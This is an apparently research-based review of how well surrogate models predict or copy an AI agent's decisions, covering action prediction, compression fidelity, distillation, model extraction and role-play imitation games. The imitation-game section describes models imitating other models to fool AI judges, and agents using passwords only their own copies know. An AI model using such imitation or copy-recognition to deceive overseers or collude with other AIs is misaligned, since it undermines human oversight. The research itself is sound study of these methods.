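### Models with no training on the agent

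*Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 55% accuracy in predicting an agent's next action. That figure comes from chess, where GPT-5 with high reasoning effort chose the moves. The predictor was also GPT-5, rather than a smaller model, but with low reasoning effort and a prompt designed for speed. It named up to three likely moves, and with three guesses it included the actual move 54.7% of the time over five runs of 30 steps. If the guesses had been independent and equally good, each would have been right about 23% of the time, though the first was probably better than the third. The researchers found that predictions were most accurate when the same model filled both roles.

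In the other two main tests, the guessing model had to predict more than the agent's behavior. In a simulated online shop, models from the GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 families had to predict both the customer's next message and the calls needed to answer it. They got 22% to 38% of the calls right, and pooling guesses from several models worked better than using one model. The third test used HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia pages. The fast model predicted what Wikipedia would return, and the agent's own model then chose its next step from that prediction. When the fast model made three predictions, one of them led to the agent's real next call up to 46% of the time.

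Li and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a cheaper and older model, to guess the next action of agents built on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-mini. It made one guess per step, with or without a memory of the agent's past runs.

| Tasks | Agent's model | Hits without memory | Hits with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (using websites) | GPT-5-mini | 19.8% | 23.7% |
| VisualWebArena (websites with images) | GPT-5-mini | 12.5% | 17.4% |
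| τ²-bench (customer service) | GPT-5.4 | 12.7% | 19.9% |
| HotpotQA (questions) | GPT-5.4 | 20.5% | 27.5% |

The last column shows the best score from six memory settings for each set. Memory helped much more on two other sets, ALFWorld (from 16.3% to 40.0%) and PDDL (from 17.6% to 33.8%), but there the model was predicting how a simulated household or puzzle would respond, not what an agent would do.

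The memory has three parts. The first is a table of how often each action has followed each other action, and how often the task then succeeded. It is like the table of past behaviour in the list of six predictors, except that it is given to a model as a hint. The second part stores pieces of past runs, including wrong guesses, and retrieves those most similar to the current situation. The third adds a warning to the prompt about any mistake that the guesser has made at least three times. On the two website sets, the warnings alone gave roughly half the improvement, and the retrieved runs gave nearly all of the rest. Adding the table to these barely helped on one set and slightly reduced accuracy on the other.

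The hit rates are low partly because the guesser had less information than the agent. In customer service and on HotpotQA, it had to predict the result of the current step before it could predict the next action. On the websites, it had not seen the page that the agent would act on. The software numbers the buttons and links on each page, and the numbers can change whenever the page loads, so a guesser that correctly predicted a click could name element 7 when the agent clicked element 12. A buyer's agent that already has the seller's instructions and messages would not have this disadvantage.

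Newer models sometimes predicted actions better. With memory, GPT-5.4-nano reached 30.3% in customer service and GPT-5.4-mini reached 32.8% on HotpotQA. But GPT-5.4-nano did worse than GPT-4.1-mini on the other three sets in the table.

Agents were also harder to predict when they were failing. On HotpotQA without memory, the guesser was right 26.7% of the time in successful runs and 12.7% in failed ones. Memory raised these figures to 34.6% and 18.5%. Li and colleagues suggest that failing agents search more erratically. If so, a company that predicts its agent's actions to find failures in advance would get its least accurate predictions in the runs that fail.

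### Can an agent predict its own next call?

In *Speculate While You Reason*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared how well models of different sizes from the same family guessed an agent's next call. The agent was Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. Each guessing model received the agent's history, followed by a few stock sentences in place of the agent's next reasoning, and had to write the call immediately.

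On MuSiQue, another set of multi-step questions, a model with 0.6 billion weights matched 4.3% of the agent's calls, one with 1.7 billion matched 14.7%, and the agent's own model matched 25.3%. On airline customer service, the three scores were 16.8%, 25.4% and 37.2%. Each test used only 50 queries, but the order was the same for a second agent, built on Qwen3.5-4B. The agent's own model was the most accurate in every test, but it still got most of the calls wrong without reasoning first.

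In *SPORK*, Bai, Lv and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a tool call an agent decides while it reasons. They cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning on GAIA, a set of general assistance tasks, at six points and made the model write a tool call from each. The call's arguments exactly matched those of the model's eventual call 7.6% of the time at the start of the reasoning, 61.0% with 80% of it, and 97.5% with all of it. On tasks like these, stopping a copy's reasoning early would make its predictions much less accurate.

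The name of the tool was much easier to predict. Across five sets of tasks, Qwen3-32B correctly named its next tool 74.6% to 99.6% of the time at the start of its reasoning. Bai, Lv and colleagues conclude that the model can already identify its next tool call before it finishes reasoning. The scores are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the HotpotQA agent, which scored 99.6%, had only one tool. The GAIA agent had two tools and scored 98.3%, while the customer service agent had 30 and scored 74.6%.

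Qwen3-4B predicted the agent's tool calls less accurately than the agent's own 32-billion-parameter model, but about three times as fast. In customer service, its predictions matched the arguments of the agent's calls 59.0% of the time, compared with 79.2% for the agent's own model. On HotpotQA and GAIA, its predictions matched only about half as often as those of the agent's own model.

Forcing a model to answer immediately can also change its answer. On 11 customer-service turns where the agent called no tool, the forced guess was always a tool call. The researchers judged that the agent should have made 9 of those 11 calls, but all 11 were wrong as predictions of what it did. Another model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, named its next tool correctly only 4.5% of the time when it used its native format for tool calls. It tended to name the tool that would finish the task, skipping the steps before it.

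Training can make an agent much better at predicting itself. Before any training, Qwen3-4B correctly predicted 29.1% of its own calls, averaged over five sets of tasks. Ji and colleagues first trained it on examples of successful runs and of the calls made in them, which raised the average to 44.1%. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for solving tasks in some rounds and for predicting its own calls in others, which raised the average to 61.2%. The paper's abstract reports only the second gain, from 44.1% to 61.2%.

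This training also changed the agent, because the same weights made the predictions and the calls. The agent's average success rate rose only from 26.4% to 27.7%, but some of the improvement in prediction may have come from the agent becoming easier to predict. The seller's company could train its agent this way, but the buyer could not.

### Training a small model on the agent's actions

In *LEAP*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) left the agent, Qwen3-32B, unchanged and trained a model about a fiftieth of its size, with 0.6 billion weights, to predict its actions. For training data, they recorded the agent on 60 to 250 tasks from each of four sets, which gave them about 930 to 1,250 examples per set. Each example paired a context with the action the agent took in it. They never gave the small model the agent's reasoning or output probabilities, and training took minutes on one chip.

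The table shows how often each guesser exactly matched the agent's recorded action on new tasks. The last two columns are for the agent's own model.

| Tasks | Small model, untrained | Small model, trained | Agent's model, no reasoning | Agent's model, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAGI (planning) | 12.8% | 75.0% | 76.6% | 97.3% |
| TaskBench (planning) | 25.0% | 75.2% | 84.8% | 96.9% |
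| τ²-bench (telecom support) | 8.0% | 63.7% | 42.5% | 65.0% |
| BFCL (various tools) | 2.0% | 66.7% | 62.6% | 91.9% |

Training mattered far more than size. On telecom support, the trained small model beat the agent's own model without reasoning by 21 percentage points and came within 1.3 points of the agent's model with reasoning. The agent's model with reasoning scored only 65.0% because the researchers had recorded the agent at a temperature of 0.6, so some of its actions depended on random draws that no predictor could know. Trained models with 1.7 and 4 billion weights scored 68.1% and 69.5%. They may have predicted the agent better than a rerun of its exact copy did, but the test had only 14 tasks and the differences are within its margin of error.

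The small model does not have to be related to the agent. The researchers repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma-4-31B as the agent. The same small Qwen model, trained on Gemma's actions, correctly predicted Gemma's next action about 80% of the time on each planning set and 73% of the time on telecom support.

The small model has to learn from the agent's own actions. When Xu and colleagues trained it on the benchmarks' correct answers instead, its score fell from 75.2% to 69.9% on TaskBench and from 66.7% to 50.5% on BFCL. The correct runs also passed through different situations, which may explain part of the drop, but the result is still consistent with the earlier distinction between fidelity and correctness.

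The small model's learning was specific to the type of task. The version trained on TaskBench matched only 23.3% of actions on OpenAGI, and the version trained on OpenAGI matched 29.6% on TaskBench, even though both sets are about planning. Within OpenAGI, the model scored 82.2% on tasks whose sequence of actions had also appeared in training and 64.5% on the others. A surrogate trained on bicycle sales might therefore predict the same seller's agent poorly when it sells a lamp, if that takes different steps.

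The amount of data mattered less. With a quarter of the examples, accuracy on OpenAGI fell only from 77.1% to 71.5%. The small model can also learn while the agent works. Starting with no training, it reached 53% on OpenAGI after 25 tasks, 67% after 75 and 74% after 250. The trading platform in the earlier example paid for 2,000 runs before it could train its student. If it only needs to predict the agent's next action, a few hundred runs might be enough, and it could collect them during normal operation.

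### What exact matches leave out

Exact matching can make a guesser look worse than it is. Ye and colleagues counted "List of Nobel laureates in physics 1970s" and "1970s Nobel Prize Physics winners list" as different searches, although they would probably return much the same pages. Stronger guessers often scored lower on HotpotQA because they wrote more varied and specific searches. Differences in wording must therefore account for part of the low scores on search tasks, but none of these studies measured how much.

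Xu and colleagues count every message to the user as the same action, whatever it says, which can make a predictor look better. The trained model's 66.7% score on BFCL includes correct predictions that the agent would stop calling tools and reply. On tool calls alone, it scored 49.2%. A seller's agent accepts or refuses an offer in a message, so a predictor could be marked correct without predicting which the agent would do.

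A few of the systems use looser tests. Bai, Lv and colleagues score the tool's name separately. They also found that a rejected guess on GAIA typically shared its first 18 tokens with the real call, but many of those tokens are probably the tool's name and punctuation, which carry little information about what the agent wanted. Ji and colleagues give partial credit for arguments that share words with the real ones, but only as a reward during training. Their published scores require an exact match.

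*DualSpec* (2026) describes a system that accepts guesses based on their meaning. A small model that reasons and a large model that does not each propose an action, and the system chooses between them based on the type of action and the small model's reasoning. The full model then checks whether the chosen action is consistent with the agent's reasoning so far. This avoids rejecting a search just because it is worded differently but, like the add-on that checked draft tokens, it could approve an action that the agent would not take.

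These hit rates don't measure how often a small model would reach the agent's final decision, because the systems return to the agent's path after every miss. Xu and colleagues came closest to letting the small model run alone. Their model guessed up to three actions in a row, and the system carried out its tool calls in a copy of the environment. When the first guess was right, the second was right about as often as the first, or more often. Even so, at 75% accuracy per action, the small model would match an entire four-step plan only about 32% of the time. At 64%, it would match a 14-step telecom support run about 0.2% of the time, so it could forecast the outcome well only if different paths usually led to the same result.

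## How faithful are compressed, distilled and extracted copies?

A small model trained on an agent's actions would rarely match the agent through a long run. A predictor with more access to the agent can make a closer copy, most directly by compressing the agent's weights.

### Storing the weights in fewer bits

Quantisation stores each weight at lower precision. A group of weights, often 128, shares a scale of evenly spaced values, and the software rounds each weight to one of them. Four bits allow 16 values. If the weights in a group run from −0.8 to 1.2, the values are 0.133 apart, and a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.533. Three bits allow only eight values, 0.286 apart, and the same weight becomes 0.629. With eight bits, the rounding error is at most 0.004.

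Some methods centre the scale on zero. For these weights, it would then run from −1.2 to 1.2, and the values below −0.8 would go unused. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh, 2026) shows that this makes the spacing 1.2 times as wide and the variance of the rounding errors 1.44 times as large. An 8-billion-weight Llama model needed 7.0 bits per weight with a centred scale to match the fidelity it reached at 5.5 bits with a shifted scale.

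The SLQ method gives more bits to the layers where rounding changes the output most. In the model Qwen3-8B, it used 8 bits for the most sensitive parts of the attention mechanism, which lets the model draw on earlier words, and 4 or 5 bits for less sensitive layers.

Pruning removes weights instead of rounding them. The simplest version sets the weights nearest zero to exactly zero. Methods such as Wanda and SparseGPT first run sample text through the model to judge which weights matter. Other methods delete whole layers.

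### How many choices compression changes

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) is the largest comparison of these methods. It covers 802 altered copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion weights. Felicio used nine kinds of alteration: three ways of rounding weights, three ways of pruning them, removing layers, rounding the model's stored work on earlier text, and adding random noise. In most of the tests, the original model wrote a text at temperature zero, and then both the original and the copy read it. Felicio counted flips, or positions where the copy's most likely next token differed from the original's.

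The share of tokens that flipped was close to the average total variation distance between the two models. The median ratio of the two quantities was 1.05, and 95% of copies had a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29. A copy with an average distance of 0.04 would therefore flip about 4% of tokens.

The limit that can be proved mathematically is looser. Suppose the seller's agent has a 70% chance of accepting $55 and a 30% chance of refusing, and its choice depends on a single token. To make refusal the likelier choice, a copy must close the gap of 40 percentage points by lowering the probability of acceptance, raising that of refusal, or both. Neither probability can change by more than the total variation distance, so the distance at that token must be at least 0.2. In general, a flip requires a distance of at least half the gap between the probabilities of the top two tokens. At the median, the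 copies had only 16% as many flips as the limit Felicio derives from this rule allows.

The ratio also held in tests whose criteria Felicio set in advance. On programming tasks, it was between 0.98 and 1.05 for all eight models tested. For three models outside the original study, 37 of 38 copies made with real compression software had ratios within the earlier range. The main exception was Mistral-Nemo, whose median ratio on code was 0.91.

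Helcig and colleagues measured the overlap (one minus the total variation distance) between compressed models and their originals. The last column of this table gives the estimated share of flips, which is 1.05 times that distance.

| Bits per weight | Model | Method | Overlap | Estimated flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Llama 3.1 8B | QTIP | 91.7% | 9% |
| 4.2 | Llama 3.1 8B | GPTQ | 93.8% | 7% |
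| 4 | Llama 3.1 8B | QTIP | 95.2% | 5% |
| 4 | Llama 3.3 70B | YAQA | 96.2% | 4% |
| 5.6 | Llama 3.1 8B | SLQ | 99.4% | 0.6% |

Simply rounding each weight to the nearest value does more damage. Felicio reports a median KL divergence of 0.0009 for this method at 8 bits, 0.108 at 4 bits and 0.340 at 3 bits. At the study's typical conversion rates, roughly 0.5% to 1.3% of tokens would flip at 8 bits, 6% to 14% at 4 bits and 10% to 26% at 3 bits. The lower figure in each range is for mathematics problems and the higher is for encyclopaedia text. At 2 bits, 94% to 100% of tokens flipped, so those copies would be useless as surrogates. Most pruned copies had a KL divergence above 0.1, so they were about as far from the original as copies rounded to 4 bits, or further.

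Helcig and colleagues also counted flips directly for one copy, a 5.7-bit version of Qwen3-8B with 99% overlap. The original model wrote answers to 15 prompts, and the copy agreed with it on 98.1% of 6,531 tokens. The 1.9% flip rate is nearly twice what Felicio's ratio implies, perhaps because the overlap was measured on different text. Agreement ranged from 96.1% for an explanation of mRNA vaccines to 99.6% for a cookie recipe. The flips changed wording or formatting but no facts.

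In this test, the copy predicted each token from the original's text. If it continued from its own output instead, and flips were independent, it would match the original for about 50 tokens on average before the first flip. A 4-bit copy that flipped 5% of tokens would match for about 20.

A small difference in probabilities may not matter much for a single decision. Suppose the seller's agent has a 70% chance of accepting $55, and a copy's total variation distance from the agent at that decision is 0.05. The copy then has at least a 65% chance of accepting. One run of the copy would match one run of the agent at least 56% of the time, compared with 58% for an exact copy. Over many runs, the copy's majority answer would still be to accept, which is the agent's more likely answer.

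But if the agent reasons for 300 tokens first, small differences at each token can add up to a much larger difference by the time it decides.

### Why KL divergence misleads across texts

Engineers usually describe a compressed model by its average KL divergence from the original. Felicio tested whether KL ranks copies in the same order as their flip rates, using pairs whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. When both copies came from the same model and were tested on the same text, the copy with more flips had the lower KL in only 0.2% of pairs. This rose to 8.1% when the texts differed, and to 10.8% when both the models and the texts differed. Total variation distance misranked 0.0%, 0.7% and 1.3% of pairs in the same three cases.

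Average KL is misleading because a few tokens with large changes can dominate it. When a model's scores change slightly, KL grows with the square of the change, while total variation distance grows in proportion to it.

Suppose one copy has a KL of 0.01 at each of 100 tokens, and another has a KL of 1 at one token and zero at the other 99, so both average 0.01. In Felicio's data, a token's total variation distance was typically a little under half the square root of its KL. The average distance is therefore about 0.047 for the first copy and 0.0047 for the second, so the first would flip about ten times as many tokens.

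Real texts differ less than this, but in the same way. In mathematics problems, most tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the KL. In encyclopaedia text, the uncertainty is more evenly spread, so the same KL means more flips. The number of flips for a given square root of KL varied about fourfold across models and texts. A buyer therefore shouldn't use a KL measured on Wikipedia to judge how well a compressed model will predict a negotiation.

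### Equal scores can hide different answers

A compressed model can score as well as its original but still predict its behavior imperfectly. In Helcig and colleagues' tests, a 4-bit version of Llama 3.3 70B kept 99.9% of the original's average score, but its overlap with the original was only 95.4%. Across four models, SLQ needed 3.3 to 4.7 bits per weight to keep at least 99% of the score, and 5.0 to 6.6 bits to reach an overlap of about 99%.

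Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, explain how this can happen. They tested 69 compressed versions of two models on coding, mathematics, tool use and other skills. Let ℓ be the number of tasks that the copy solves and the original fails, and d the number that the original solves and the copy fails. On N tasks,

copy's score = original's score + (ℓ − d)/N.

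A predictor that used the copy to forecast whether the original would succeed would be wrong on ℓ + d tasks. If ℓ and d are both 10 out of 100, the copy and the original have identical scores, but the forecast is wrong on 20% of the tasks.

Engineers often use KL to choose between compressed versions, but it worked badly for this. Among the versions closest to the original, the rank correlation between KL and average score was 0.00 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and −0.24 (not statistically significant) for Devstral Small 2. KL correlated much more strongly with the total number of mismatches, ℓ + d, at 0.94 and 0.55 respectively. A copy used for prediction needs few mismatches, so KL can help choose between versions of one model even where KL doesn't indicate which version is better at the tasks.

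The flip rate doesn't measure how much each flip matters either. Felicio compared two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B with the same KL divergence and nearly the same flip rate on mathematics problems. Removing the smallest weights cut the score by 33.3 percentage points, while pruning with Wanda raised it by 4.8. The first copy must therefore have wrongly forecast the original's success or failure on at least a third of the problems, and the second on at least 4.8%.

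### What a compressed copy saves

Compression saves less than switching to a much smaller model. In Helcig and colleagues' tests, copies with about 99% overlap produced 1.7 to 2.9 times as many tokens per chip as the originals, so each token cost 34% to 60% as much. Part of the gain came from needing less hardware, as when Qwen3-32B ran on one chip at 5 bits per weight, compared with two at 16 bits. The largest gain was 3.7 times, for a 3.6-bit version of Llama 3.3 70B.

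Stronger compression can also make a model write more. On school mathematics problems, a 4.2-bit version of Qwen3-8B used 2.9% more reasoning tokens than the original, while the 5.7-bit version used no more. The extra tokens barely affect the running cost, but they are another sign that the 4.2-bit version reasons slightly differently.

Building the copy takes fairly little computing time. Measuring how sensitive each part of an 8-billion-weight model is to rounding took about 15 hours on one chip. A simpler estimate is 10 to 100 times faster but needs a slightly larger copy to reach the same fidelity. Predictors can also download ready-made versions of popular models. Nikolić and colleagues report that hundreds exist for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B alone.

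For all of this, the predictor needs the target's weights and has to know which version the target runs on. If the seller's company serves a 4-bit model to save money, the exact copy is that 4-bit model, and the 16-bit original is only a surrogate.

### Training a student on the target's probabilities

A student has its own weights, which training adjusts until its outputs resemble those of the target, or teacher. Take the three replies to the $55 offer, with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10% for the teacher and 60%, 20% and 20% for the student. The usual training objective multiplies each of the teacher's probabilities by the logarithm of the student's, adds the results and reverses the sign:

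−(0.5 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.2) = 1.060.

A perfect student would still get 0.943, because the teacher's reply is uncertain. The difference of 0.117 is the KL divergence between the teacher and the student, so reducing the objective brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's.

Trainers often raise the temperature of both models during distillation. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's probabilities become 43%, 38% and 19%, which gives the student a stronger signal about the less likely replies. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues tested the value of this information on image recognition in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025). When they gave students only the teacher's top choice for each image, the benefit of distillation shrank, especially with few training images.

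A student with the same design as its teacher could in principle become an exact copy, but in 2021 Stanton and colleagues showed that it usually doesn't. With enough examples, a small network for recognising handwritten digits reached more than 99% agreement with its teacher. But when they distilled ResNet-56, a larger image network, into another network of the same design, agreement stayed far below 99%, even after they added computer-generated images to the training set. They also found low fidelity with another network design, a larger image collection and a set of film reviews.

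The main problem was that training failed to find weights that matched the teacher, even on the training examples. Making the student larger had very little effect.

Copying a teacher imperfectly can make a student model more accurate, since a student can only outperform its teacher by disagreeing with it. Some of Stanton and colleagues' ResNet-56 students outperformed their teacher. When trained on more images, the students agreed with the teacher more often but became less accurate.

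Lanzillotta and colleagues found that fidelity and improvement go together when the student has less data than its teacher had. On one image collection, distillation raised accuracy from 35% to 61% when the student had a tenth of the images, but added only 2 percentage points when it had all of them. Students that gained more also tended to agree with the teacher more, although none agreed with it completely. The two studies are compatible because a student with little data has much to gain from copying a better teacher, but one that is already as good as its teacher does not.

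### Do distilled language models answer like their teachers?

Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, trained language models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights on the outputs of larger models and tested them on 19 sets of tasks. Small students' agreement with a 14-billion-weight Qwen teacher was as high as 89.1% on AddSub (addition and subtraction problems) and 94.5% on MultiArith (multi-step arithmetic problems).

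These are easy problems, so much of the agreement may come from both models being right. Two models cannot agree for that reason on questions with no single right answer, such as whether to accept $55 for a bicycle.

Students with higher scores did not agree with their teachers more. On four of the six sets of mathematics problems, a student's score did not correlate significantly with its agreement with the teacher. On the other two, the correlation was negative, at −0.63 and −0.37. Larger students also tended to agree with the teacher less than smaller ones, but in the earlier experiment with models trained on an agent's actions, larger students predicted the agent slightly better on telecom support.

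Ramesh and colleagues also compared the written reasoning by counting the short word sequences shared by the student's and teacher's texts. Distillation increased this similarity, but the similarity did not correlate significantly with the student's score on any of the six sets. A student can therefore reach the right answer with different reasoning. This matters little to a buyer who needs only the final price, but it makes the student less useful for predicting which tools an agent will call.

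One of their three training methods addresses the student's drift into situations it never saw in training. The student generates half of the training texts, and the teacher supplies its probabilities at each position in them. Like DAgger, the method requires access to the teacher throughout training.

Two students of the same teacher can also turn out differently. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (Cui and Pei, 2026) reports experiments with small GPT-2 models in which even small random changes to the students' starting weights could make the students less similar to the teacher and to each other. A trading platform that relies on one student would not notice this variation, so it might train two or three and check how often their forecasts differ.

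Distillation doesn't always save computing power. Lanzillotta and colleagues trained a small language model on books with three teachers of different sizes. With two of the three teachers, distillation used computing power less efficiently than ordinary training, because the teacher also had to process the training text.

### Training an imitator on answers alone

An extracted imitator learns by treating each of the agent's replies as the correct continuation of the conversation. If the seller's agent answers a $55 offer with "Deal", training makes "Deal" more likely in that context, but the imitator never learns that the agent had a 40% chance of asking for $65 instead.

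Many similar conversations can make up for this. If the agent accepts 70 of 100 similar offers, an imitator that treats them alike will learn that the chance of acceptance is about 70%. But it may instead learn each answer separately and become too confident.

Cui and Pei found signs of overconfidence in student models that learned from one sampled answer to each biomedical question. The students' answers varied less than the teacher's. In another test, where all the students had the same training answers and starting weights, their answers varied very slightly more than the teacher's, so the drop in variation may depend on how the students are trained.

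Collecting five answers per question instead of one raised R², a measure of how well the variation in a student's answers tracked the variation in the teacher's, from 0.071 to 0.138. The best method combined the teacher's and student's answers, with more weight on whichever varied less, and reached 0.152. All of these values are low, and the models were tiny by current standards.

How much an imitator loses by not seeing the teacher's probabilities depends on the task. Ramesh and colleagues tested one method that trained students only on the teacher's written answers and two that used its probabilities. On mathematics and common sense, the first method did about as well on average as the other two. On following open-ended instructions, only the two that used probabilities improved significantly on ordinary training. These scores measure how well the students did the tasks, not how often they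 agreed with the teacher.

### Accuracy, fidelity and style in extracted models

Security researchers call this model extraction. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2020), Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues distinguished two goals, accuracy and fidelity. Someone who wants a free substitute for a commercial model needs accuracy, while someone studying how the model fails needs fidelity. A buyer trying to predict the seller's agent also needs fidelity.

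In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on 0.3 to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Human raters judged these imitators competitive with ChatGPT, but on tasks that the training data did not cover well, the imitators were little or no better than before training. They had picked up ChatGPT's style more than its factual accuracy.

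That experiment tested the imitators' ability rather than their fidelity, but an imitator that can't solve a problem will usually fail to predict a target that can. An imitator of the seller's agent might reproduce its friendly tone and still accept offers that the agent would reject. Imitators can now start from much stronger models than in 2023, which may have narrowed the gap in ability.

Imitating an agent on one kind of task is easier than imitating everything it can do. Xu and colleagues trained a small model only on an agent's recorded actions, and it predicted most of the agent's next actions correctly. This was close to extraction, except that the researchers ran the agent themselves. They could choose its tasks and record every tool call, whereas a buyer sees only the seller's messages.

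The computing needed to produce such data costs little at current prices. If each reply from an agent on GPT-6.2 Astra costs 3.6 cents, 1,000 replies cost $36. Generating 150 million tokens would cost $6,000 for the output alone. When the buyer queries the seller's own agent, the seller pays for the computing and is therefore likely to limit the number of queries.

### Access, cost and measured fidelity

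The fidelity figures below come from different tests. Overlap is measured on single tokens that follow the target's own text, while the other figures are measured on final answers or single actions. An empty cell means none of these studies provides a comparable measurement.

| Copy | Access | Building cost | Running cost compared with target | Measured fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed, 5–6.6 bits (Helcig and colleagues) | Weights | About 15 hours on one chip for 8 billion weights; less with a simpler method | 34–60% per token | About 99% overlap |
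| Compressed, about 4 bits (Helcig and colleagues) | Weights | | | 94–96% overlap |
| Compressed, 3 bits (Helcig and colleagues) | Weights | | | 92% overlap |
| Pruned (Felicio) | Weights | | | |
| Distilled student (Ramesh and colleagues) | Probabilities or answers, depending on method | Training on one chip | 4–11% as many weights | Up to 89–95% of final answers on easy arithmetic |
| Imitator of an agent's actions (Xu and colleagues) | Recorded actions | 930–1,250 examples per set of tasks; minutes on one chip | 2% as many weights | 64–75% of next actions |
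| General imitator of ChatGPT (Gudibande and colleagues) | Answers | 0.3–150 million tokens of answers, plus training | | |

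## Can a different model play or forecast the agent?

A buyer's agent may have neither the seller's model nor a record of the seller's past sales. It can still use whatever model it has to role-play the seller's agent, replying as that agent would, or to forecast what that agent will do.

For a single reply, playing the agent and forecasting it cost about the same. For a long run, forecasting is much cheaper, because a model that plays the 40-step agent has to take all 40 steps. That would cost $2.43 on GPT-6.2 Astra with caching. Having Astra read the agent's 10,000 tokens of starting context and write a 500-token forecast would cost about 10 cents.

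### Telling one model to imitate another

In Alan Turing's imitation game, a human judge exchanges written messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a machine. Mitropolsky and colleagues tested role-play with a version in which the judge is an AI model and has to tell whether its partner is another copy of the same model or a different model instructed to imitate it.

The study included 2,160 trials with nine models available in April 2026, with 25 or 40 trials per pairing. The imitator was given only the name of the model it had to play, and the judge could send up to 40 messages. In another 945 trials, the imitator could first question a copy of the model it would play. The table shows how often each imitator convinced the judge, averaged over the other eight models as judges.

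| Imitator | Convinced the judge | After questioning a copy of the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7% | 91.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.5% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 78.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.1% | 69.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 56.5% | 53.7% |
| Mistral Large | 49.5% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 39.5% | 42.5% |
| Ministral 8B | 38.0% | 18.8% |

Stronger models were generally more convincing. Questioning the target first made little difference for most models, but Ministral, the smallest, became half as convincing. The effect also depended on the target. After questioning, Gemini got much better at playing Claude Opus but worse at playing Mistral Large. The researchers read some of the transcripts where questioning had made the imitation worse, and found that the imitator sometimes reduced the target's style to a checklist or a slogan and overdid it.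 A model that read a few of the seller's messages before playing the seller's agent could make the same mistake.

Some imitators were easier to detect in longer conversations. In a small experiment where Gemini imitated Claude Opus, Claude judged correctly 40% of the time after one turn and 90% after three or more. In the main trials, where Claude could stop at any point, it detected Gemini in only 22 of 40. Gemini fooled Ministral, a weak judge, nearly every time, regardless of the conversation's length.

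### Why a convincing imitation can still decide differently

Whether an imitation passes depends on the judge as well as the imitation. Claude Opus accepted GPT-5.4 as another Claude in all 40 trials, and accepted a real copy of itself in 39 of 40. GPT-5.4 recognised a real copy of itself in only 7 of 39 trials, so even an exact copy, the best possible surrogate, failed this test 82% of the time.

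GPT-5.4 often rejects its partners, which also affects the ranking because it judged every model except itself. Without its verdicts, Gemini and Claude Opus would each have convinced the judge about 82% of the time, much closer to GPT-5.4's 90.7%. In a smaller test, Mitropolsky and colleagues had each judge assess imitations of several models. DeepSeek accepted 83% to 96% of each model's imitations, while Gemini accepted at most about 3%.

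Judges also relied heavily on style. Most conversations included questions about things like the partner's identity, tone or formatting. When the researchers told Claude Opus to ignore such evidence and test its partner's abilities instead, it caught Gemini in only 1 of 25 trials. It caught Qwen3 32B in 7 of 25, compared with 24 of 25 before. Mathematics or coding questions can't separate two models that both answer correctly, even if the models would respond differently to a $55 offer.

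Even a judge that asked about the bicycle would learn little from one reply. Suppose the seller's agent accepts $55 with probability 0.7 and the imitator accepts it with probability 0.3. The imitator would be a bad surrogate, since it would usually refuse an offer that the agent would usually accept. But either could accept or refuse, so a judge that made the offer once could tell which one it was dealing with at most 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

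An imitator can also fail the test and still be a good surrogate. Mitropolsky and colleagues describe an agent that asks its partner for a password that only copies of the agent know. An imitator that matched all the agent's decisions about price but didn't know the password would fail immediately.

To measure how well role-play predicts decisions, a tester would have to put the target and the stand-in in the same situations and compare their choices. Tests in which a small model imitates a larger one in a game or negotiation appear to be rare. In Anthropic's office market, the smaller model that sold the folding bike for $38 had the same seller's instructions as the larger one, but it was not role-playing as that model.

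### Asking a model what it would do

The agent's own model is an obvious candidate for forecasting what the agent will do. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua et al., 2024) tested whether models including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B could predict their own answers better than another model could.

The researchers trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. In a typical question, the model had to predict the second character of its response if it were given the phrase "Near the summits of Mount" to complete. If it would write "Fuji", the correct answer was "u". In other questions, it had to predict whether it would give an even number, or whether it would choose the option that made more money. It had to answer without writing out any reasoning. They then trained a different model on the same number and kind of examples about the first model, and tested both on new sets of tasks.

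Llama correctly predicted its own behaviour 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o correctly predicted Llama's behaviour 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. More data did not close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

Models also seemed to do more than recall what they had learned about themselves in training. The researchers trained GPT-4o further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about GPT-4o's own behaviour. This changed how GPT-4o answered other questions too. Where its answers had changed, its predictions of its own answers matched the new ones 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7%.

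Training also improved the probabilities that Llama gave to its own possible answers. On one set of questions, the average error fell from 23 to about 9 percentage points, even though the training examples showed only its most likely answers. This would help a buyer who needs to know whether the chance of acceptance is 70% or 90%.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may work out its answer internally and then read off the property in question, such as the second letter. This would explain why the method failed on long outputs. When the model was to write a movie review or a story, predictions of the review's sentiment, the main character's name, or the response's length were no better than always guessing the most common answer.

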